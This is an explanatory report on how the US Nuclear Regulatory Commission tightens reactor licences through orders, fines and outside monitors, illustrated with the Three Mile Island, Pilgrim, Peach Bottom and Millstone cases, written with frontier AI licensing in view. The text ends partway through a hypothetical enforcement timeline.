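# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightens reactor licenses after safety violations, and what could carry over to frontier AI licensing

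## Reactor licenses and the means of changing them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors and acts against companies that break its rules. A Commission of up to five members heads the agency, and the staff carry out inspections and issue most enforcement documents. When a reactor licensee (a company that holds an NRC license) breaks a requirement, the NRC can fine it and can also change the terms on which the plant runs. It can change them by an order, by an order whose terms the licensee has accepted in advance, or less formally by a letter that records the licensee's promises. Any agency that licensed frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would also need a way to add duties to licenses it had already granted.

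### What an operating license contains

An operating license permits a named company to run a particular reactor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the Commission grants it for a fixed term of at most 40 years and attaches whatever conditions and limitations it considers appropriate and necessary. Some of these are license conditions, which are duties specific to that plant or company. The most detailed are the technical specifications, which set binding operating limits.

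The applicant drafts the technical specifications and must derive them from the plant's safety analysis report, the study of how the reactor would behave in normal operation and in accidents. This requirement comes from section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36). The applicant also summarizes its reasons for the limits, but only the limits are binding, because the reasons do not become part of the specifications.

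The consequences of crossing a limit depend on the kind of limit. A safety limit caps a variable, such as pressure, to protect one of the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in. If the reactor exceeds it, the licensee must shut down, notify the NRC and review the cause, and may not restart until the Commission authorizes it. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of working equipment or performance with which the plant may run. Below that level, the licensee must shut down or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* gives the example of emergency diesel generators. A plant with two or more available might run indefinitely, a plant with one for only seven days, and a plant with none would have to shut down within 12 hours. Surveillance requirements make the licensee test and inspect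 the plant to show whether it is within its limits. The remaining specifications cover design features, such as construction materials, and administrative controls, which include management, procedures, recordkeeping and audits.

All this detail lets the NRC prove a breach. An NRC description of technical specifications gives the example of a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which then becomes the limit in the license. An inspector can establish a breach from the plant's pressure record and the license alone, and the licensee cannot reply that a slightly higher pressure was prudent on the day. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order, or for Modification, Suspension, or Revocation*, the NRC must also serve a notice that gives the dates and facts and identifies the particular provision at issue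 before it can begin to impose a fine. Without a written limit, the agency would have to show that the licensee had run the plant unsafely in some general sense, which is much harder.

Some requirements are less clear-cut. Whether a licensee's audits were good enough, for example, is a matter of judgment, unlike a pressure reading. Some licenses from before 1969 also came with no designated technical specifications. For these, the rule treats the entire safety analysis report as the technical specifications.

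### The statutory powers and the safety standard

The NRC's authority comes from Congress, chiefly through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gives it broad power to license and regulate civilian nuclear materials and reactors. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024, that Act and two later statutes allow the agency to issue notices of violation, fines, demands for information, and orders. Section 234 of the Act covers the fines. The NRC issues orders under 10 CFR 2.202, which sets out the procedure and allows it to modify, suspend or revoke a license or take "such other action as may be proper".

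The agency must use these powers to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety. Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2025) presumes that a licensee provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, the technical specifications, the license conditions and any orders, because compliance gives "reasonable assurance" that the plant is safe. The agency therefore does not judge each plant directly against the adequate protection standard from day to day. The NRC (2026) kept the presumption when it revised the policy in February 2026.

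The presumption does not always hold. The NRC may require more than its existing rules do if new information reveals a hazard that nobody foresaw, or shows that a known one is substantially more likely than was thought. The NRC may also let a plant keep running in breach of a requirement if the breach adds little risk. If a breach is so serious that protection is no longer adequate, or shows that the licensee has lost control of its plant, the NRC may demand immediate action, up to a shutdown.

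The NRC does not need a violation to tighten a license. Under 10 CFR 2.202, it may base an order on alleged violations or on "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that it considers sufficient. The agency cannot impose fines without the precise written baseline. The baseline also helps greatly with orders, because a documented breach is the easiest ground to defend, but it is not required.

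### The instruments, from mildest to most severe

| Instrument | What the NRC does with it | Does it bind the licensee? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | Charges a breach of an existing requirement and normally asks for a reply on causes and corrective steps | The NRC can compel the reply; the notice adds no new operating duty |
| Civil penalty | Fines the licensee, up to $372,240 per violation for each day it continues | Yes, as a debt; the license stays as it was |
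| Demand for information | Asks for facts that will help it decide whether to issue an order | Yes: the licensee must answer under oath |
| Confirmatory action letter (CAL) | Records what the licensee has agreed to do about a safety concern | Not as an order, though the NRC expects the licensee to keep its word |
| Confirmatory order | Puts terms that the licensee has accepted in writing into an order | Yes, with the same force as an order made after a hearing |
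| Order imposed without consent | Changes the license or requires other action | Yes, once in effect; the licensee may demand a hearing |
| Suspension | Stops some or all licensed activity for a time | Yes |
| Revocation | Ends the license | Yes |

The last two are also orders under 10 CFR 2.202. The ranking is based on how far each instrument intervenes in plant operations, so the CAL ranks above the fine although it has less legal force. The NRC classes CALs as "administrative actions" that supplement enforcement. If a licensee breaks a promise recorded in a CAL, the agency considers issuing an order.

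The NRC's policy is to use an order, rather than a fine, when it wants to stop an activity. It does not want a fine to be so heavy that the licensee can't operate safely or goes out of business. The size of a fine depends largely on the licensee's conduct. Unless the agency uses its discretion to adjust the amount, there are only three possible results: no penalty, a base amount, or twice the base amount. A licensee will normally pay nothing if it found the problem itself and fixed it promptly and thoroughly, and twice the base amount if it did neither.

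An order usually takes effect only after the licensee has had an opportunity for a hearing. The NRC can make it take effect immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was willful.

### How the NRC grades violations

NRC staff grade violations under two systems. The older one, which the agency calls traditional enforcement, has four severity levels, with level I the most serious. To set the level, staff weigh the violation's actual and potential consequences, its effect on the NRC's ability to oversee the plant, and whether it was willful, which includes careless disregard as well as deliberate breach.

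The NRC defines a level I violation as one that resulted in, or could have resulted in, serious safety or security consequences, such as when a safety system failed when the plant needed it. Level II covers significant consequences, such as when a safety system was inoperable for an extended period, and level III covers moderate ones, such as when it was inoperable for a relatively short period. Level IV violations are less serious but of more than minor concern. Licensees must also correct minor violations, which fall below level IV, but the NRC takes no enforcement action for them.

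A violation can rank high even if nobody was hurt. In the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, the paper behind the 2026 changes, staff describe a "substantial" potential consequence as a near miss, in which only luck kept the plant within a regulatory limit. Their concern is whether the licensee had adequate control of the situation. They also proposed to state that violations typically rank at level III or above if they are willful, or if a licensee's officials impeded or influenced the NRC and so likely changed a regulatory decision. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that this wording was vague and asked the NRC to keep the old text. The NRC also received a complaint that the word "likely" invited arbitrary conclusions. Staff replied that no two cases are the same and kept the new wording. The Commission approved the revisions, subject to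 edits, in November 2025, as its secretary recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025).

Most violations at operating power reactors go through the second system, the Reactor Oversight Process. Staff grade each inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of risk. The color helps determine how much extra oversight the plant receives. A licensee's failure to meet its own standards can also produce a finding, even without a violation. Violations that come with a colored finding do not normally get a severity level or a fine. Staff use traditional enforcement for violations that were willful, had actual consequences or impaired the NRC's oversight.

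The NRC recently changed the words attached to two of the colors. Green still means very low safety significance and red still means high. White used to mean "low-to-moderate" and yellow "substantial". Staff proposed "low" and "moderate" instead, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists updated definitions of both colors in the July edition of the staff's manual. The thresholds did not change. Some staff opposed the new wording because a white finding still counts as an escalated case, which gets formal review, and a licensee might reasonably ask why a matter of "low" significance belongs in that category. The objection has some force, because a grade is partly meant to show the company how worried the regulator is, and "low" sounds mild for a finding that gets formal review.

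A single event can also receive both grades. Suppose a worker willfully skips part of a maintenance job and a safety pump fails as a result. Staff may give the willful act a severity level and the pump failure a color. The trade association called this double counting, and staff answered that agency guidance already provided for both.

Escalated cases consist of violations at levels I to III, violations tied to white, yellow or red findings, and all fines and enforcement orders. Level IV violations and those tied to green findings usually end as noncited violations, which the NRC only documents, if the licensee corrects them. For a violation at level I, II or III, the NRC may, at its discretion, issue an order instead of a fine or in addition to one. The Enforcement Policy is only a policy statement, and the Commission may depart from it.

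The NRC seldom goes beyond a notice. In 2024 it took 73 escalated actions across everything it regulates, including medical and industrial uses of nuclear material. Of these, 54 were notices without a fine, 14 were notices with proposed fines (totaling $188,000), and five were orders, three of them confirmatory. All 18 actions against operating reactors were notices without a fine. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports 71 actions for 2025. Orders that tighten a reactor's license after a violation are therefore rare, and evidence about how they work has to come from a few cases.

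### Requested amendments, imposed changes and outside petitions

Licensees initiate most changes to their licenses. A company that wants to alter its equipment or operating limits in a way its license does not allow must apply for an amendment and persuade the NRC that the plant will still be safe. When the NRC imposes a change, the agency must instead set out the violations, hazards or other facts that justify it, and the licensee may contest them.

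The NRC must also normally justify an imposed change under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.109, if the change is a backfit, meaning a new or changed requirement for a plant that already has its license. Under 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC does not need this justification if the licensee consents. A licensee that consents also gives up its right to a hearing and to review by the Commission or the courts on the matters agreed. Consent saves the agency a good deal of work, which is one reason to expect it to prefer a confirmatory order, now often reached through mediation, to an order that it would have to defend.

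Any person may also ask the NRC, under 10 CFR 2.206, to open a proceeding to modify, suspend or revoke a license, or to take other action. The petitioner writes to the Executive Director for Operations, who leads the staff, and must specify the action wanted and the facts that support it. The director of the responsible office then has "a reasonable time" either to open the proceeding or to explain in writing why not. The decision therefore rests with the same staff who could have acted without a petition. If the director refuses, the commissioners may decide on their own, within 25 days, to review whether the director abused his or her discretion, but they will not consider requests for such a review.

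## Orders from Three Mile Island to Millstone, 1979 to 1998

In four cases between 1979 and 1998, the NRC issued orders to licensees after it came to doubt that they could run a reactor safely. Only the first case followed an accident. In the other three, the problem was mostly the company's management, which is harder to measure than coolant pressure and harder to fix by amending a license.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 to 1985

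Metropolitan Edison ran two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. In March 1979 an accident wrecked Unit 2. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut down. On July 2 the Commission ordered the company to keep Unit 1 in cold shutdown, with the reactor off and cool, and promised a hearing before any restart. The Commission wrote that, after the accident, it lacked "the requisite reasonable assurance" that the company could run Unit 1 safely. It did not accuse the company of a violation at that unit. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, had also declared his "strong opposition" to reopening Unit 1 until the company resolved several serious issues, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

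The NRC gave its detailed reasons and terms on August 9, in its *Order and Notice of Hearing* (1979). Part of the problem was the design. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both Unit 1 and Unit 2, and NRC staff had found its reactors unusually sensitive to disturbances in the secondary system, which carries heat away from the reactor to make steam. For example, the steam generators held relatively little water, and trouble with their water supply did not directly shut the reactor down. This put a heavy burden on operators, and operator errors had made the Unit 2 accident considerably worse.

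The NRC had already told the other companies that ran Babcock & Wilcox reactors to change certain pressure settings at once, and in May 1979 it had issued orders confirming further changes that the companies had committed to make.

Unit 1 had extra problems. Radioactive liquids or air from the wrecked reactor might reach it, the emergency plans were deficient, and the Commission had questions about the company's management. Two days earlier, the NRC's general counsel had sent the commissioners a draft (Bickwit, 1979, *TMI-1 Order*). Its list of concerns included only the accident's impact on the company's management and technical resources. In the final list, the Commission also questioned whether the management was capable in the first place.

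The order listed eight "short-term actions" that the NRC's reactor director wanted finished before restart. Metropolitan Edison would have to improve the emergency water supply to the steam generators, retrain and re-examine every operator, test its emergency plan, and separate Unit 1's pipes and ventilation from Unit 2's. It would also have to show that it had the managers and money to run one reactor while cleaning up the other. Some longer-term work could continue after restart if the company had made reasonable progress on it.

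A three-member licensing board would hold the hearing near the plant, with some sessions in the evening or on weekends so that more of the public could attend. The Commission asked the board to decide whether the short-term actions were "necessary and sufficient", so a neighbor who joined the case could argue that the conditions were too weak.

The restart question could then go through two reviews. One was the ordinary appeal, first to an appeal board and then to the Commission. The other was a quicker review in which the Commission could lift the shutdown while the appeals continued. The NRC later described the quicker review as involving "the most discretionary aspects" of its enforcement authority. Bickwit's draft gave the Commission 25 days to decide once the staff had certified that the short-term work was complete.

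The Commission wanted the board to move quickly and attached a tentative schedule, but the reactor stayed shut for about six years. The licensing board favored restart, but the appeal board reopened the record on management. In June 1984 the licensee, by then called GPU Nuclear, asked the Commission to step in. According to the NRC, the company argued that the appeal board was seeking unnecessary perfection in the record. Three Mile Island Alert and the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the request. The Commission had also asked the parties in 1984 whether alleged falsification of leak measurements at Unit 2 called for more hearings, and the NRC was still dealing with that question in a February 1985 order. The Commission let the reactor restart later that year, after years of argument about the company's integrity, which new pumps and procedures could not settle.

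### Pilgrim and the limits on hearings, 1982 to 1983

On January 18, 1982, the NRC ordered Boston Edison to overhaul the management of its Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. Over two and a half years, the agency had found breakdowns in the company's control of design, maintenance, procedures and reporting. A system meant to close certain valves automatically was partly out of action, and significant amounts of radioactive material could escape if those valves failed to close. Boston Edison had also told the NRC that it had corrected errors in safety systems when it had not. When it later documented those errors, it did not tell the NRC that its earlier statement had been false.

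The order took effect immediately but let the plant keep running. Boston Edison had 30 days to submit a plan for NRC approval, covering design changes, training, management oversight and the accuracy of what it told the agency. It also had to hire an independent organization to evaluate its management and propose solutions. The NRC fined the company $550,000, which Massachusetts described as the largest fine the agency had ever imposed on a nuclear plant licensee.

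Boston Edison did not ask for a hearing, but Francis Bellotti, the attorney general of Massachusetts, did. He did not object to the order itself, but he wanted to argue about whether the plant should keep running, whether the company's plan was adequate, and what further improvements the plant needed. After five months without an answer he sued, and on July 30, 1982 the Commission denied his request.

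By two votes to one, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, in the D.C. Circuit's *Bellotti v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983). Judge Robert Bork reasoned for the majority in four steps:

1. Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding". Whether someone qualifies therefore depends on what the proceeding is about.
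2. The Commission decides what it is about. If outsiders could decide, any order about a plant would open up every possible complaint about that plant, and some hearings would hardly ever end.
3. The Commission had confined this proceeding to whether the order should be sustained. Boston Edison would develop its plan outside the proceeding.
4. Only someone who opposed the order could be affected by a proceeding confined in that way. Bellotti did not oppose it, so he had no right to a hearing.

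A licensee that finds an order too harsh can thus demand a hearing, and a neighbor who finds it too weak cannot.

Bork thought the limit sensible because the NRC preferred to spend its resources on inspection rather than litigation. If every improvement allowed a general inquiry, he argued, staff would write narrower orders and settle more matters informally, where the public would see less. Bellotti could still petition the staff under 10 CFR 2.206, and the courts could review an arbitrary refusal. Bork also pointed out that the public keeps its automatic right to a hearing when the NRC proposes to loosen a license, and loses it only when the agency is making a plant safer.

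Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, arguing that the NRC had shut the public out by combining two of its earlier rulings. In 1978 it had ruled that a person can get a hearing only if some possible outcome of the case might harm their interests. In 1980 it had ruled that it could limit the case to whether its order should stand. If the licensee accepts the order, the only possible outcome is that the order stands. That outcome leaves the plant somewhat safer, so in law it harms nobody and nobody has a right to be heard. Wright quoted Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner who had opposed the policy and called the hearing "a sham". Bradford objected that staff could close off public debate about a dangerous plant by ordering a minimal improvement.

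The NRC had told the court that narrow hearings encourage licensees to consent to orders, because a broader hearing could consider harsher measures. Wright answered that Congress had given the public a right to take part, and that the agency could not trade this right away to get settlements. He thought a petition under 2.206 was no substitute, because the agency could choose whether to hear it. The NRC could avoid endless hearings, he said, by confining each one to the problems that had led to the order. Federal law barred states from regulating radiation hazards themselves. He also found it odd that the NRC had to consult a state before finding that a license change raised no significant hazard, yet could exclude the same state from a case about severe hazards.

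Bork was more convincing than Wright about unlimited hearings, but his worry about delay is weaker. He wrote that Wright's approach would hold up new safety requirements, although the order against Boston Edison had taken effect the day the NRC issued it. A wider hearing was also possible, since the Commission itself had asked a board whether its conditions for Three Mile Island were sufficient. That hearing took years, which supports Bork's worry about delay. After *Bellotti* the Commission could still choose to hold a hearing like that, but an outsider could not require one.

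Neither judge recorded when the NRC closed the Pilgrim order, and the order does not seem to have fixed the plant's problems permanently. At a meeting in August 1989, an official cited Pilgrim and Peach Bottom as examples of problem plants whose restarts had needed special panels, according to the minutes (NRC, 1989). A hearing on whether the 1982 order went far enough might have helped, though nothing in the case proves it.

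### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received information that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran in southern Pennsylvania. A week later the agency ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling.

The NRC described its first findings to all reactor licensees in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). For at least five months, operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or been inattentive on duty, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and managers knew or should have known. Operators had also played video games and at times left the control room area unattended, according to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record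 Fine of $1.25 Million* reported an NRC official's testimony that three of the four operators and their shift superintendent had once been asleep at the same time.

The NRC already had warnings about Peach Bottom. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep. A year later NRC staff criticized a complacent attitude in the plant's operations and fined the Philadelphia Electric Company for a series of operator errors. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the staff's main account of the case, describes these events. The company paid $485,000 in civil penalties over Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, but the penalties did not stop operators from sleeping on the night shift.

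The order required the company to explain how it would meet all the rules while the reactors stayed cold, and to submit a detailed plan for NRC approval before asking to restart either one. The NRC left the company to work out what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

The company's first plan, in August 1987, blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of replacement operators, an outdated plant culture, and headquarters' slowness to notice how bad things had become. In October the staff replied that the company had not dealt with its basic inability to find and fix its own problems, and had not connected its proposed actions to the causes of those problems. The staff put off further review until they received a better plan. According to Three Mile Island Alert, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to evaluate its own plants, found that same month that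 the company had taken little demonstrable action to hold corporate management accountable.

The company sent the first part of a revised plan in November 1987. It had earlier admitted only to being slow, but now conceded that corporate management had "failed to recognize the developing severity of the problems". It traced nine issues in the shutdown order to four root causes and listed specific corrective actions for each cause. In January 1988 the industry institute reported directly to the company's board of directors. In March the chairman and the president retired. The new leadership, which included an executive vice president responsible only for nuclear power, revised the plan again in April.

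A panel from the NRC's regional office and headquarters reviewed the plan, asking whether the company had found the right causes, whether its actions were broad enough to address them, and whether it would finish them in time. The staff accepted the plan in October 1988, and carrying it out became the essential condition for restart. Inspectors would check separately whether the plan was working, which was sensible because a company can complete every task and still have operators who don't take the work seriously.

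In August 1988 the NRC had also proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in its history. It also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present and former operators, its first against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. Staff had considered revoking the operators' licenses but decided against it because the operators had retrained and mostly admitted their part, and because management bore much of the responsibility for letting the habit spread.

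The company reported losing $58 million on the shutdown in 1987 alone, about 46 times the fine. The staff thought that this loss should already have sent a clear message to the industry. They defended the fine as an addition to the deterrent, but it was so small by comparison that it cannot have added much.

The order lasted two years. In April 1989 the Commission voted 3 to 0 to lift it (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). The company still had to complete a checklist of technical items before running the plant at full power.

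### Millstone and the outside monitors, 1995 to 1999

The three reactors at Millstone, in Waterford, Connecticut, were already shut when the NRC issued its orders. Northeast Nuclear Energy, a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities, held the licenses. Unit 1 shut down in November 1995 for planned refueling. In the months before, NRC staff had found that its refueling practices and spent fuel cooling did not match its safety analysis report. Northeast Nuclear Energy shut Units 2 and 3 in February and March 1996 after finding safety equipment that it could not rely on. Callan (1998), then head of the NRC staff, described what happened next to the Commission in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*.

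The NRC kept the licensee from restarting the units on its own authority, though it did not need to order a shutdown. It first sent letters demanding an account of the licensee's corrective actions before each restart. In June 1996 it moved all three units to the most serious category of its watch list, so only the Commission could authorize their restart. It then issued two orders, each bringing in outsiders to check a different part of the licensee's recovery.

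The first, on August 14, 1996, was a confirmatory order about the design of the plants. The licensee agreed to hire a team of independent engineers, subject to the NRC's approval, according to an NRC press release (1996). The engineers would verify, for selected systems, that the licensee had found and corrected mismatches between its plants and its paperwork. The licensee was already doing this work, but the NRC wanted someone else to check it because the company's own quality assurance had failed to catch the problems before. The verification became one of the key issues in the staff's assessment of whether Unit 3 was ready to restart, as the NRC (1998) told the commissioners.

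The second order, the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), dealt with employees who had been afraid to raise safety concerns. In it, NRC staff described a workplace whose managers tended to punish people for raising them. Workers and others were taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, a sign that the licensee's own channels did not work. The licensee's internal studies had reached much the same findings from 1991 onward. The NRC had cited it for violations and taken escalated enforcement action, but the problem had persisted.

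Before restarting any unit, the licensee had to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and protecting those who raised them. It also had to retain an outside organization to watch it carry out the plan. The licensee had 30 days to propose the organization, which the NRC would approve or reject. Nobody on the monitoring team could have previously been directly involved in the Millstone activities the team would oversee. The NRC would also approve the monitor's plan of work, after publishing it and holding at least one public meeting.

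At least once a quarter, the monitor had to report to the NRC and the licensee at the same time, so the licensee could not see and soften the findings first. The licensee had to respond to each recommendation. If a worker brought the monitor a safety concern, the monitor was to encourage the worker to take it to the licensee or, failing that, to the NRC. If the worker would do neither, the monitor passed the concern to the NRC and protected the worker's identity, though not from the NRC.

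The licensee chose Little Harbor Consultants as the monitor. The NRC approved the firm in April 1997, more than five months after the order, subject to a final check of its financial independence. The licensee held the contract and paid the firm. To reduce this conflict of interest, the contract barred the firm from any further work for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order closed. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, explained that the bar was meant to give the firm no reason to write favorable reports in the hope of later business.

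Little Harbor interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. It judged the licensee against 12 attributes that it considered typical of a strong safety culture. It also used those attributes to evaluate four tests that the licensee had set for itself, and in April 1998 it told the NRC that performance on all four was good enough for restart. The NRC staff ran their own team evaluation, compared the results, and concluded that Little Harbor's findings were accurate and thorough. Callan said the staff still relied "considerably" on those findings.

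The Commission authorized the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998, and the reactor started in July, a little over two years after shutting down. The monitor stayed on because the order was to last until the licensee had corrected the original conditions "to the satisfaction of the NRC". In January 1999 the NRC staff recommended closing the order. Allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four or five months, and surveys showed that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns. Staff from GPU Nuclear, which had spent years defending its own management in the Three Mile Island hearings, had also assessed the employee concerns program favorably.

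The commissioners voted to close the order even though the staff wrote that the programs still had "some fragility", with a reorganization under way. The NRC also had not finished an enforcement case about possible retaliation in 1997, and did not expect to finish it until after the Commission had considered closure. In voting, Commissioner Merrifield relied partly on the licensee's plans for further independent audits (NRC, 1999).

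The licensee wanted to hire Little Harbor for some of that later work, which its contract forbade. The staff did not object to changing the contract. They considered the firm suitably critical, and local residents had asked that it stay in some role. The decision may well have been harmless. But a ban on future work keeps a monitor honest only if the monitor expects the ban to be enforced, and the next firm in Little Harbor's position would have reason to doubt that.

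The NRC fined Northeast Utilities a record $2.1 million, and the company nearly went bankrupt paying for repairs while the reactors earned no income, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017).

### Shutdown, restart approval and outside monitors by 1998

A long shutdown was the strongest pressure the NRC could apply, but for years the agency had no settled rule for when to order one. Congress's audit agency, the GAO (1987), found that the NRC had no guidelines for utilities on when safety or management problems were bad enough to close a plant, and that the commissioners could not agree on specifics. At Peach Bottom, NRC staff recorded complacency in 1986 but let the plant run, then closed it within a week of learning how common sleeping on duty was. A licensee could not easily have told from that history which report would lead to a shutdown.

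The NRC made more progress on restarts. When it shut down Peach Bottom, it had no set criteria for allowing a reactor to restart. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) judged its handling of that restart reasonable but recommended written criteria. These would have the NRC approve the utility's corrective plan, inspect the work, get an independent review of the NRC's own actions, and involve the public. The NRC adopted guidelines along these lines in March 1990. At Millstone, the staff used a manual chapter on restart approval, with a checklist.

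The public's role in these decisions shrank over this period. At Three Mile Island, outsiders could join a formal case and dispute whether the conditions were sufficient. The Peach Bottom restart involved nine public comment meetings, by the GAO's count. At Millstone, the NRC also took comments in public meetings, and its October 1996 order limited any hearing to whether the order should be sustained, the same restriction that Bellotti had fought. People at a public meeting cannot compel the staff to answer, but meetings are faster than a formal case. Peach Bottom and Millstone both restarted in about a third of the time that Three Mile Island Unit 1 took.

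Staff review also requires trained people. The official who discussed restart panels in 1989 called them effective but "resource intensive", and a new inspector needed about 18 months to qualify fully. Outside monitors can do some of this work for the agency, but less than one might expect. After May 1998, with Little Harbor still in place, NRC staff visited Millstone about every three weeks and carried out two evaluations, each lasting a week.

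The monitor's role had changed since Pilgrim, where the outside organization was as much a consultant as an inspector and had orders to help Boston Edison solve its problems. At Millstone, Little Harbor had to report to the NRC as well as to the company that paid it. This arrangement worked as well as it did partly because the NRC could check Little Harbor's findings against its own. An agency without inspectors who understood the plant would have had to take the findings on trust. The NRC required independent assessments again in 2004, at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

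## How an order takes effect and is contested: the rules of 1991 to 2015

The NRC's 1982 order to overhaul Pilgrim's management bound Boston Edison immediately, before any judge had looked at the agency's evidence. The rules then gave companies no fast way to object to such an order. The NRC rewrote its procedure for orders in 1991, added a quick way to challenge immediately effective ones in 1992, and clarified in 2015 who has to prove what. All three changes are now in 10 CFR 2.202.

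### What an order and its answer must contain

The NRC must state the grounds for every order, whether violations, hazards or other facts. Under eCFR's *Orders*, the government's online text of section 2.202 as of July 2026, it must also specify the action it proposes, the date the order takes effect and the issues for any hearing. Bellotti lost because the NRC has the power to choose those issues.

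The licensee has 20 days from the date of the order to answer in writing and under oath, unless the order sets a different period. The answer must admit or deny each allegation and set out the facts and law on which the licensee relies. If the licensee does not consent to the order, it must also explain why the NRC should not have issued it. The licensee can use the same answer to demand a hearing on all or part of the order.

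Anyone else whom the order may adversely affect also has 20 days to request a hearing. The licensee only has to ask for one, but under section 2.309 others must show standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the outcome. They must also raise at least one specific dispute that the presiding officer (the judge or board that hears the case) accepts as suitable for a hearing.

The NRC can make an order effective immediately to protect the public or because the violation was willful, but it must give its reasons in the order. Willfulness is enough even without immediate danger, so the NRC could, but need not, use this ground against a company that deliberately falsified a record with no bearing on the reactor's safety. A decent argument for this power is that the NRC depends heavily on what licensees tell it, and a company that has broken one rule on purpose may break others while it waits for a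 hearing.

### Challenging immediate effect

Demanding a hearing does not suspend an immediately effective order. The licensee must comply until the case ends, which can take years, unless it wins a separate and much faster challenge to the order's immediate effect.

The licensee brings that challenge by filing a motion with the presiding officer, either with its answer or earlier. The licensee must argue that the order, including the need for immediate effect, rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. It must give specific reasons and attach affidavits (sworn written statements) or other evidence. The NRC staff have five days from receiving the motion to respond in writing.

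The presiding officer can decide from written filings alone. Any party may ask for live testimony, and the presiding officer may order it if it would help with the decision. Even then, the parties cannot obtain subpoenas or use discovery to demand each other's documents, so a licensee may have to attack the staff's evidence without seeing all of it. The NRC (2015) did not expect live testimony to cause delay, and added that a delay would not affect safety because the order would stay in force.

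Adequate evidence is a low standard. The NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), which first proposed this kind of challenge, compares the standard to the probable cause police need for an arrest or a search warrant. The staff must have reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the willful violation happened, or that the ordered action is necessary. A sworn statement from an NRC official who knows the case can be enough, even if the official did not witness the events. Under the proposal, the presiding officer does not weigh the staff's evidence against the licensee's, and must draw every inference in the staff's favor.

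Suppose an inspector swears that two technicians told her their supervisors had made them invent test results. The licensee produces three supervisors who swear they did not. At a full hearing, where the staff must normally show that their account is more likely true than not, the licensee might win. On a motion challenging the order's immediate effect, the staff should win, because the technicians' account gives a cautious person reason to believe the charge and the supervisors have only contradicted it. The licensee would do better to show that neither technician worked at the plant at the time, which would make the staff's information untrustworthy.

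A licensing board described the standard somewhat differently in 2005. According to the NRC, the board wanted "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence" that the licensee had violated a requirement, and evidence of the same quality that the violation was willful or posed a risk that called for immediate action. This sounds more demanding than the comparison with an arrest. It is also too narrow if taken literally, since the NRC can base an order on a hazard without any violation. The present text avoids this problem by requiring adequate evidence for the grounds of the order, whatever they are.

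The NRC justified the low standard partly by pointing to government contracting, where courts had let agencies suspend companies from bidding before a hearing. In those cases, the government's interest was significant and the risk of a wrongful suspension was slight. The risk is less clearly slight for a reactor licensee, because the evidence may be secondhand and nobody weighs the licensee's reply. The agency accepted that risk because it did not want to wait for a full hearing before acting on trustworthy information about a danger.

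If the presiding officer finds adequate evidence, the order remains immediately effective. That is the agency's final decision on immediate effect, so a licensee that wants to challenge it further has to go to court. If the presiding officer rules for the licensee, the officer must promptly refer the ruling to the Commission, and the order stays in force at least until the Commission acts. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime, because section 2.202 forbids a stay of immediate effect at any time, whether or not the licensee asks for one.

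The asymmetry makes sense if an unsafe restart is much worse than a licensee losing money while it waits for the commissioners to confirm a correct ruling. A presiding officer may have had two weeks and a few affidavits to work with, and if a mistaken ruling took effect at once, a reactor could restart in an unsafe condition before the commissioners had looked at the case. The arrangement follows from the NRC's choice in 1990 to put public safety above any private interest that conflicted with it. But section 2.202 sets no deadline for the Commission, so a licensee that has won its challenge can remain under the order for as long as the commissioners take to decide.

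### An imagined order, day by day

Suppose that on March 2, 2027, the NRC orders an imaginary company, Lakeshore Power, to shut down its only reactor. Inspectors believe managers falsified tests of the emergency diesel generators, and the agency makes the order immediately effective.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Must the reactor stay shut? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The NRC issues the order, alleging a willful violation and a risk to safety | Yes |
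| March 10 | Lakeshore demands a hearing and files a motion against immediate effect, with affidavits | Yes |
| March 11 | The NRC refers the motion to a presiding officer | Yes |
| March 15 | The staff file their written response, five days after receiving the motion | Yes |
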